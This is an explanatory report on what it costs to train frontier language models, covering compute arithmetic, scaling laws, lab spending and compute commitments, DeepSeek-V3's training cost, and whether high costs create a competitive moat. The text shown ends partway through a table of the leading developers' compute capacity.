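# The Cost of Training Frontier Language Models: Competitive Barrier, Efficiency Gains and AI Self-Improvement

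## How a language model is trained and how the computing is priced

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Building one of the strongest models occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. The industry calls organisations that train their own models "labs", whether they are start-ups or divisions of Google. Labs spend much of their money on compute, which means calculation by computer chips or the capacity to do it.

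The "frontier" is the set of the strongest models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues define it by capability. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a countable criterion instead: a model is "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A model can meet one definition but not the other, and capability matters more for questions of competition because customers pay for it. Some labs release "open-weight" models, whose weights (the numbers inside the model) anyone can download. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

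### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine its output for a given input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. It uses text that software has split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens, or about seven tokens for every five words.

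In pretraining, the first stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, this process produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of grammar, facts and computer code but only continues text.

Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check that a calculation is right or a program runs. Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run, the run that produces a released model.

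Inference is the use of a trained model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. It now takes more computing per question because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which produces many more tokens. Training also involves inference, since in RL the model has to generate each attempt before it can be rewarded. RL therefore costs more than one would estimate from a simple count of its arithmetic.

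### Counting the arithmetic

The unit for that count is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token, and this is roughly what inference takes. Training needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward one, or 4N. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly counted 6N FLOP for each training token, and for D tokens:

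training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

This rough rule omits the computation that grows with the length of the passage a model processes at once. That part was small at the 1,024 tokens of the 2020 experiments but can be considerable for the long documents that models process today. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, N must count only that fraction. The rule underestimates the computation for RL, because generating the attempts takes about 2N operations per token, on top of the 6N per token for whatever the model then trains on.

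### Scaling laws

Increasing N or D lowers the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token of a text, on average. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a power law as model size, data or compute grows. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so doubling compute lowered the loss by about 3%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked how best to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to one formula:

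L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Minimising L while holding 6 × N × D fixed gives the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, and the result was that both should grow in about equal proportion. The 2020 paper had advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. DeepMind tested the new result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

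*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, corrected the constants in that formula. They recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published curve did not fit them. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and it puts the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had in fact used for Chinchilla. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A lab that expects heavy use of a model will often train a smaller one on far more text, because each token of inference then costs less.

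Lowering the loss is expensive because the exponents are small. When parameters and tokens grow together in the best proportion, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power of −0.178, a figure that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) derives from the same data. Doubling the compute removes about 12% of that excess. Halving the excess takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes another 50 times, or about 2,500 times the original amount.

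Such steps lower the loss only slightly. With the corrected constants, using about 850 times as much compute, from Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁶, would lower the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.86. This extends the curve far past the models it was based on, so its shape is more trustworthy than the second decimal. But small differences in loss can accompany large differences in performance. With the same constants, the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam-style test that covers dozens of subjects.

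Test scores show a similar pattern. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, it plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of training compute and, separately, of inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people misread these charts. Each equal step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the compute by the same factor, so a steady climb means that each further gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the one before.

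Loss is not the same thing as capability. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, still rates loss highly as a research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he notes that labs can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss takes no account of the RL that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how much that omission matters. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on a broad index of capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%), so a good deal of recent progress has come from outside pretraining. The multiples above also hold only for a fixed method, and better methods reach the same loss with less compute.

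### From FLOP to dollars

Labs buy or rent chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally for computer graphics and happen to suit the arithmetic of training. The usual measure of quantity is the GPU-hour, one GPU running for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the conversion that Epoch AI uses:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

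Peak FLOP per second is a chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for the model's own arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Multiplying peak FLOP per second by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the useful FLOP in one GPU-hour. Dividing the total FLOP in the training run by that figure gives the number of GPU-hours, and multiplying this number by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost of the computing.

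At 20 tokens per parameter, a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model with about two trillion parameters, trained on about 41 trillion tokens of text. Suppose the chips have a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a variant with slower memory and connections. If utilisation is 35% and each GPU-hour costs $2, one GPU-hour yields about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP, so the run needs about 400 million GPU-hours and costs about $800 million. A cluster of 200,000 chips would finish it in twelve weeks.

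Real training runs can be much smaller than the example. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Under the example's assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million.

The bill rises in proportion to the price and in inverse proportion to utilisation. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume utilisation between 15% and 35% and a price between $1.50 and $3.00. Across those ranges the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs anything from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion:

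| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2.00 an hour | At $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.84 billion | $1.12 billion | $1.69 billion |
| 15% | 936 million | $1.40 billion | $1.87 billion | $2.81 billion |

Two dollars an hour is on the low side for late 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). List prices at the big cloud companies can be much higher. IntuitionLabs found Amazon charging $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance. At $2.74 an hour, the $800 million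 would rise to $1.1 billion. A lab that owns its chips pays less than any of these rates suggest. Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud prices were about twice as high, on average, as those calculated by spreading the purchase price of hardware over its working life.

RL raises the cost per FLOP because generating text keeps a chip less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for RL in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is. If a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into RL at 10% utilisation and the rest into pretraining at 35%, the total at $2 an hour would be $1.2 billion, and RL would account for nearly half of it. Less precise number formats lower the cost because a chip works faster with them. For a model trained in the 8-bit format FP8, Denain and Wu raise the chip's peak to 1.513 × 10¹⁵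 FLOP per second. If utilisation held at 35%, the original $800 million would fall to about $520 million for the same FLOP count.

Costs this large raise two questions. The first is whether they protect the leading labs from competition. They keep out anyone who cannot raise the money, but a rival that can raise it, or that finds a cheaper way to reach the same capability, may not be held back for long. The second is whether AI systems that do AI research would improve AI faster if the cost of training were removed. These systems also need compute to test ideas and train improved models, so the cost may limit how fast they can make progress.

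## What counts as the cost of a frontier model

The $800 million in the earlier example covers only one final training run. A lab also pays for the experiments before it, the chips that serve its customers, its staff, and capacity ordered years in advance. News reports call any of these the "cost" of AI, although the largest can be a thousand times the smallest.

Four of the amounts concern compute, and the narrowest is the cost of the final training run. Research compute covers all model development, including final runs, experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that the lab never releases. The lab's total compute bill also includes the inference that serves customers. Commitments are contracts to buy or lease capacity, mostly in later years. Staff costs are additional, and companies rarely report researchers' pay separately.

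### Final runs within research compute

Labs seldom publish how they divide their compute. In January 2026, however, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Both also publish most of their models. Denain and Wu could therefore compare each company's research budget with the price of the runs behind its released models. They set the results beside Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI:

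| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, the research budgets come from the share-offering documents. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu took each released model's FLOP count from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula given earlier. A lab spends the money some months before a model comes out, so they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later. Utilisation, rental prices and some of the FLOP counts are uncertain, so they drew random values for them 50,000 times and recalculated the share each time, which gave a range and a middle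 value.

The ranges are wide, and MiniMax's figure is the least certain. A large part of its final-run spending went on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model that cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. That is slightly too low, because the research budget still includes the Hailuo experiments. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI also gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025 alone, more than the $141 million total for those months and the preceding quarter combined. If the twelve-month total was higher than $141 million, the share was lower than 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, since its disclosed budget covers only computing services from other companies and leaves out any hardware of its own.

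These percentages are shares of spending. A dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between tests. If experiments ran at half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending. That correction doesn't come close to making final runs the larger part of the total. Three companies are a small sample, but the pattern holds even though their budgets differ more than twentyfold.

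Earlier work assumed that experiments added much less. Cottier and colleagues took the compute for developing a model to be 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, based on disclosures about three early language models and on Meta's computing infrastructure. The shares in the table imply a multiplier of 4 to 10. The ranges differ partly because the older one covers work on a single model, while the newer one covers a company's whole research programme, including work that failed. A frontier lab has to pay for that work too, because it cannot know beforehand which experiments will fail. A follower that learns from others' results may avoid some of that expense.

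### Hardware and staff

The cost of a training run also depends on how one accounts for the cost of the chips. Cottier and colleagues charged each of the 41 models in their main sample only for the value that the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. On that basis, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times as much. For the frontier models in general, the purchase price was ten to a hundred times the cost of the run.

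The $40 million is the cost of the resources the training run used up. The $800 million is closer to what a newcomer must raise before it can start, unless it can rent the chips. Entry at the largest scale has since become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to operate.

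Staff accounted for a large share of development costs in the 2024 study. Cottier and colleagues estimated pay for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B from the contributor lists in the published papers, with assumptions about how much of each person's time the project took. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model including company shares, and 19% to 33% without them. Energy made up 2% to 6%.

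Company accounts give a more recent picture, though with all of a company's expenses as the base instead of the cost of one model. Epoch AI's breakdown covers three firms in 2025:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
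| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other costs | counted with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The columns for the Chinese firms are based on published accounts. Anthropic's is based on press reports of projections that the company made in December 2025 and called optimistic. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's $2.7 billion inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that the other 60% was spent on inference. In these figures, research compute was the largest single item at MiniMax and Z.ai, and at Anthropic it exceeded staff and all other non-compute costs combined. Staff made up about 25% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just under the range from 2024.

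### The whole compute bill

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That is fourfold growth per year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Those recent figures come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which the company first published on 26 October 2026 and has since amended several times. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that went on research, and less than a third on serving customers. Research compute for those six months therefore cost more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimated for all of 2025. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567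 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Third-quarter spending was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

The last jump overstates how much more compute the company had. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that about half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, went on capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice. The company told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same compute under multi-year contracts. It did not disclose the premium, so outsiders cannot calculate precisely how many chips the quarter's spending paid for.

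Compute was also the largest part of total spending. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts operating expenses at $17.5 billion. Subtracting the compute bill and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations leaves about $5.6 billion for everything else, including salaries and marketing.

The figures for OpenAI are coarser. In 2025 Epoch AI relayed reports that the company's cloud bill for that year would exceed $15 billion, about three times what it spent on compute in 2024. That implies about $5 billion for 2024, but Denain and Wu assign that much to research alone, so either the multiple is too high or the two counts differ in scope. If the bill tripled again in 2026, in line with the growth rate Josh You gives, it would reach about $45 billion. That is somewhat more than Anthropic's third-quarter rate, but it is an extrapolation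 rather than a disclosed figure.

### Commitments for later years

The largest figures quoted are mostly for money that labs have not yet spent. Labs order chips and data centres years ahead, when they can only guess at their future sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the tenth percentile.

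Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $518 billion to about $900 billion, partly because journalists worked from different versions of the prospectus. Reuters saw a confidential draft and described it in a story that KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Forlini used the first public version. Rijo covers the 2 November amendment, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers the 10 November amendment.

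| Total | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported on 29 September | Planned spending with six partners over about a decade |
| $542–567 billion | First public version, 26 October | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
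| $900.9 billion | Amendment, 10 November | The same kinds of commitment, updated |

The parts that make up the $518 billion are public. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $252.5 billion, leases of equipment connected with the chip company Broadcom for $161.2 billion, and the chip maker AMD for about $20 billion. The remaining $84.5 billion is the most that Anthropic might spend with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under agreements that it can largely cancel at 90 days' notice. The draft total therefore includes optional spending, but about 80% of it was money that Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use.

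Forlini's October range leaves out some commitments in the same prospectus, which also lists $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic's own data centres and up to $120.5 billion for chips owned by SpaceX, another Musk company. If neither overlaps with the range, the total is between $788 billion and $813 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a similar figure of roughly $800 billion, based on the same document. The rise from $518 billion to $895 billion in five weeks was therefore partly due to differences in what was counted, although Anthropic also signed larger deals. For instance, its minimum payment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the draft to $121.3 billion in November.

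The $895.4 billion total includes some commitments that are not firm and omits some expected payments. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), which leaves about $682 billion. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. The total also excludes $150–175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

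Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about half before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The $70.7 billion is therefore the figure to compare with compute spending, which is running at $40 billion a year. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about two years of payments at $70.7 billion a year. After that, Anthropic depends on sales, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, notes that most of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and have no long-term contract.

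Only a rough counterpart is available for OpenAI. In September, before Anthropic's prospectus was public, the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put planned compute at $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic. Given what happened to the Anthropic figure, the OpenAI figure deserves caution until OpenAI breaks it down.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

At the other extreme, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a training cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which it released with open weights in December 2024. Many people took this figure to show that the American labs' budgets were unnecessary. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down by stage. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, further training to handle longer passages took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million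 GPU-hours costs $5.576 million.

The number is consistent with the amount of computation that training required, though some commentators doubted it. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the pretraining hours, that implies an ordinary utilisation of 23%, measured against the H800's peak speed in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about a tenth of the published total.

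DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is a believable price for a final training run at rental rates. It excludes experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, and it assumes chips rented at $2 an hour, although DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, the research behind a $5.6 million run would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in compute. Buying the cluster would have cost at least tens of millions of dollars, based on the ratios Cottier and colleagues found between hardware prices and the cost of a run.

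The misreading in early 2025 came from comparing this narrow figure with broader or older ones. *LLMs4All* (2025) repeats a common comparison between DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $50–100 million for GPT-4. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 almost two years earlier, and chips and methods had improved since then. Other comparisons used American labs' annual spending, which includes everything DeepSeek's figure omits. Many people also took the figure to be the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the company released in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further in several stages, and the $5.6 million covers none of them.

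A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released five months earlier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which have faster interconnects than the chips DeepSeek used. It performed no better than DeepSeek-V3. At $2 an hour, its training cost about $62 million, eleven times as much as DeepSeek's. Most of the gap arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek had made a final training run of this quality much cheaper, but it had not shown that one could build and run a frontier lab for $6 million. Its chief executive said that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

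### The most expensive single run

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% interval: 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the cost would rise from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Amodei expected billion-dollar runs sooner, with costs close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the two years after that.

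The faster forecast did not hold at OpenAI, where all the final runs of 2024 together cost about $500 million. No price has been published for the largest run of late 2026, but the budgets allow a rough estimate. If OpenAI does spend about $45 billion, 60% of it goes to research (the share Epoch AI's figures imply for Anthropic in 2025), and final runs still take 9.6% of research compute, the year's final runs will cost about $2.6 billion in total. If the largest takes between a third and a half of that, it will cost between $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion.

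Other evidence suggests a lower cost. Anthropic's research compute for the first half of 2026 cost between $4.5 billion and $8.9 billion, so at the same 9.6% its final runs would have cost at most about $850 million, divided among several models. That fits McCandlish's remark that most Claude models of the year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $160 million under the earlier assumptions. The International AI Safety Report also puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The best estimate for the most expensive run of 2026 is about $1 billion, though half or double that would fit the evidence nearly as well.

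Such a run would still fall short of the 2024 forecast, because Cottier and colleagues projected the cost of hardware spread over its life. That cost averages about half the rental price, so a run that costs $1 billion to rent counts as roughly $500 million by their measure. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, costs double in about nine months, so the forecast would be less than a year early.

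## When high training costs protect the leading labs

Almost no organisation can afford a training run that costs about $1 billion, within a research programme several times as expensive. This is a barrier to entry, a cost that a newcomer must bear before it can compete. It may or may not be a moat, a lasting advantage that protects a firm's profits or lead from rivals. High training costs stop a university department from challenging OpenAI, but they don't stop Google, which can pay the same bills. Firms that can all afford to enter can still compete away one another's profits.

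### Fixed costs, sunk costs and escalation

The cost of training is fixed because a lab pays the same amount whether the model answers a thousand questions or a trillion. It is also sunk, since a lab whose model fails cannot get its money back by selling the training run. Chips are less of a sunk cost because their owner can rent them out.

Fixed costs create economies of scale, because a lab with more customers spreads the same research over more revenue. In the 2025 accounts that Epoch AI compared, Anthropic spent 91 cents on research compute for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax and Z.ai, which are much smaller, spent $2.68 and $6.78, although young firms also spend ahead of their sales. Anthropic's ratio has since fallen. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion spent serving customers.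 Subtracting the cost of serving customers from the company's $8.9 billion compute bill leaves about $6.5 billion for research, or 40 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn's figure for research compute, $9.7 billion, exceeds the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.

In the extreme case, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could, which economists call a natural monopoly. Most markets with high fixed costs have room for more than one firm, and a simple model shows how many. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets it out for firms that sell identical products. If N equal firms share total sales of S, each sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that as margin, so it earns S/N² before paying its sunk cost ε. Firms enter until that profit only just covers ε:

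N = √(S/ε)

If buyers spend $100 billion a year and it costs each firm $1 billion a year to compete, the market has room for ten firms. If it costs $10 billion, there is room for three. As the market grows, it has room for more firms, so a fixed cost of competing protects the leading labs less over time.

Some markets stay concentrated however large they grow. Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a book that first appeared in 1991, studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries. John Sutton's explanation was that firms often choose their own sunk costs, which makes those costs endogenous. They spend on advertising or research to make their product more attractive, and a bigger market makes such spending more worthwhile. The leading firms outspend one another, and the price of competing rises along with the market. In the version that Sheldon gives, a firm that chooses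 quality u pays

F(u) = ε + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1)

where a is the unit cost of research and γ measures how steeply the cost climbs with quality. Once the market is very large, its size drops out of the result:

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

If γ is 2, doubling quality takes about four times the spending and there is room for two firms. If γ is 10, doubling it takes about a thousand times the spending and there is room for six. Steeply rising costs therefore help competitors, because a firm that spends far more than the others gets only a slightly better product.

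The number of labs the market has room for depends heavily on what buyers will pay for a better model. With a fixed training method, halving a model's excess loss takes about 50 times the compute. If buyers regarded that as a doubling of quality, γ would be 5.6 and there would be room for four labs. If they regarded it as a tenfold improvement, γ would be 1.7 and there would be room for two. Nobody has measured how buyers value loss, so these figures are only illustrative.

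Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of Sutton's predictions. Markets with escalating costs had higher minimum levels of concentration, and those minimums fell more slowly as the markets grew. Sheldon adds that several firms can spend heavily without driving one another out if they follow separate lines of research and their products are poor substitutes, an exception that matters for AI. AI labs have escalated their spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

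### The economists' case for concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They argued that training costs were rising so fast that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer labs, and they thought this had already influenced several deals in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, while Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra warned that the AI market could tip as internet platform markets had, leaving one or a few survivors after years of losses.

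They left the outcome open because the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Since then, revenue has grown faster than compute spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) uses annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The two companies' compute spending has grown three- or fourfold a year.

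Network effects, another reason to expect tipping, are weaker in AI than they were for platforms. Facebook becomes more useful to each member as others join, but ChatGPT does not. Users' conversations can serve as training data, but *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that labs now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning in specially built environments, where user data matters less.

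Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is cheap relative to the market. In their example, $1 billion of training and $5 billion of inference bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. The $1 billion covers only the final training run, but a lab that wants to stay at the front has to pay for all its research. OpenAI's compute budget for 2025 was about a third of the $50 billion it planned for 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of that 2025 budget went to research. That is about $8 billion, compared with the $13 billion of revenue that Goldstein and Salib cite. In the simple model with $100 billion of sales, replacing $1 billion with $8 billion reduces the number of firms the market can support from ten to three.

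High training costs are not in themselves unlawful, so competition authorities have focused on who controls chips, data and distribution. According to Korinek and Vipra, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified three risks in 2024: firms might restrict access to critical inputs, use their position in existing markets to distort the market for AI models, or extend their dominance through partnerships. American, British and EU authorities expressed similar concerns in a joint statement that July.

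Competition authorities later focused more on particular business relationships. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could affect other developers' access to computing and make it harder for the two labs to switch suppliers. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation because Microsoft had not gained control of the company. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta's rules for WhatsApp shut out rival AI providers.

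### The moat argument

The claim that training costs give the leaders a moat goes further than the claim that entry is expensive. It rests on four premises:

1. A model's capability depends on the compute behind it.
2. Few organisations can finance that compute.
3. Buyers pay much more for the best model than for one that is slightly worse.
4. Rivals cannot get the same result more cheaply.

Together, the four premises imply that the lab that spends the most will have the best model, earn the most from it and outspend everyone again. Whether the premise about cheaper imitation holds depends on how fast training costs fall and how much followers can copy. The other three can be tested against what happened to the labs in 2025 and 2026.

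### Compute and capability

Scaling laws support the link between compute and capability for a lab that keeps its method fixed, but rival labs use different methods. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that each extra dollar of training has bought less advantage over open-weight models, partly because most pretraining text is public. But the paper is mainly about pretraining, and labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

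Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, based on disclosures about electrical power, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres. It expresses the totals as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
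| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

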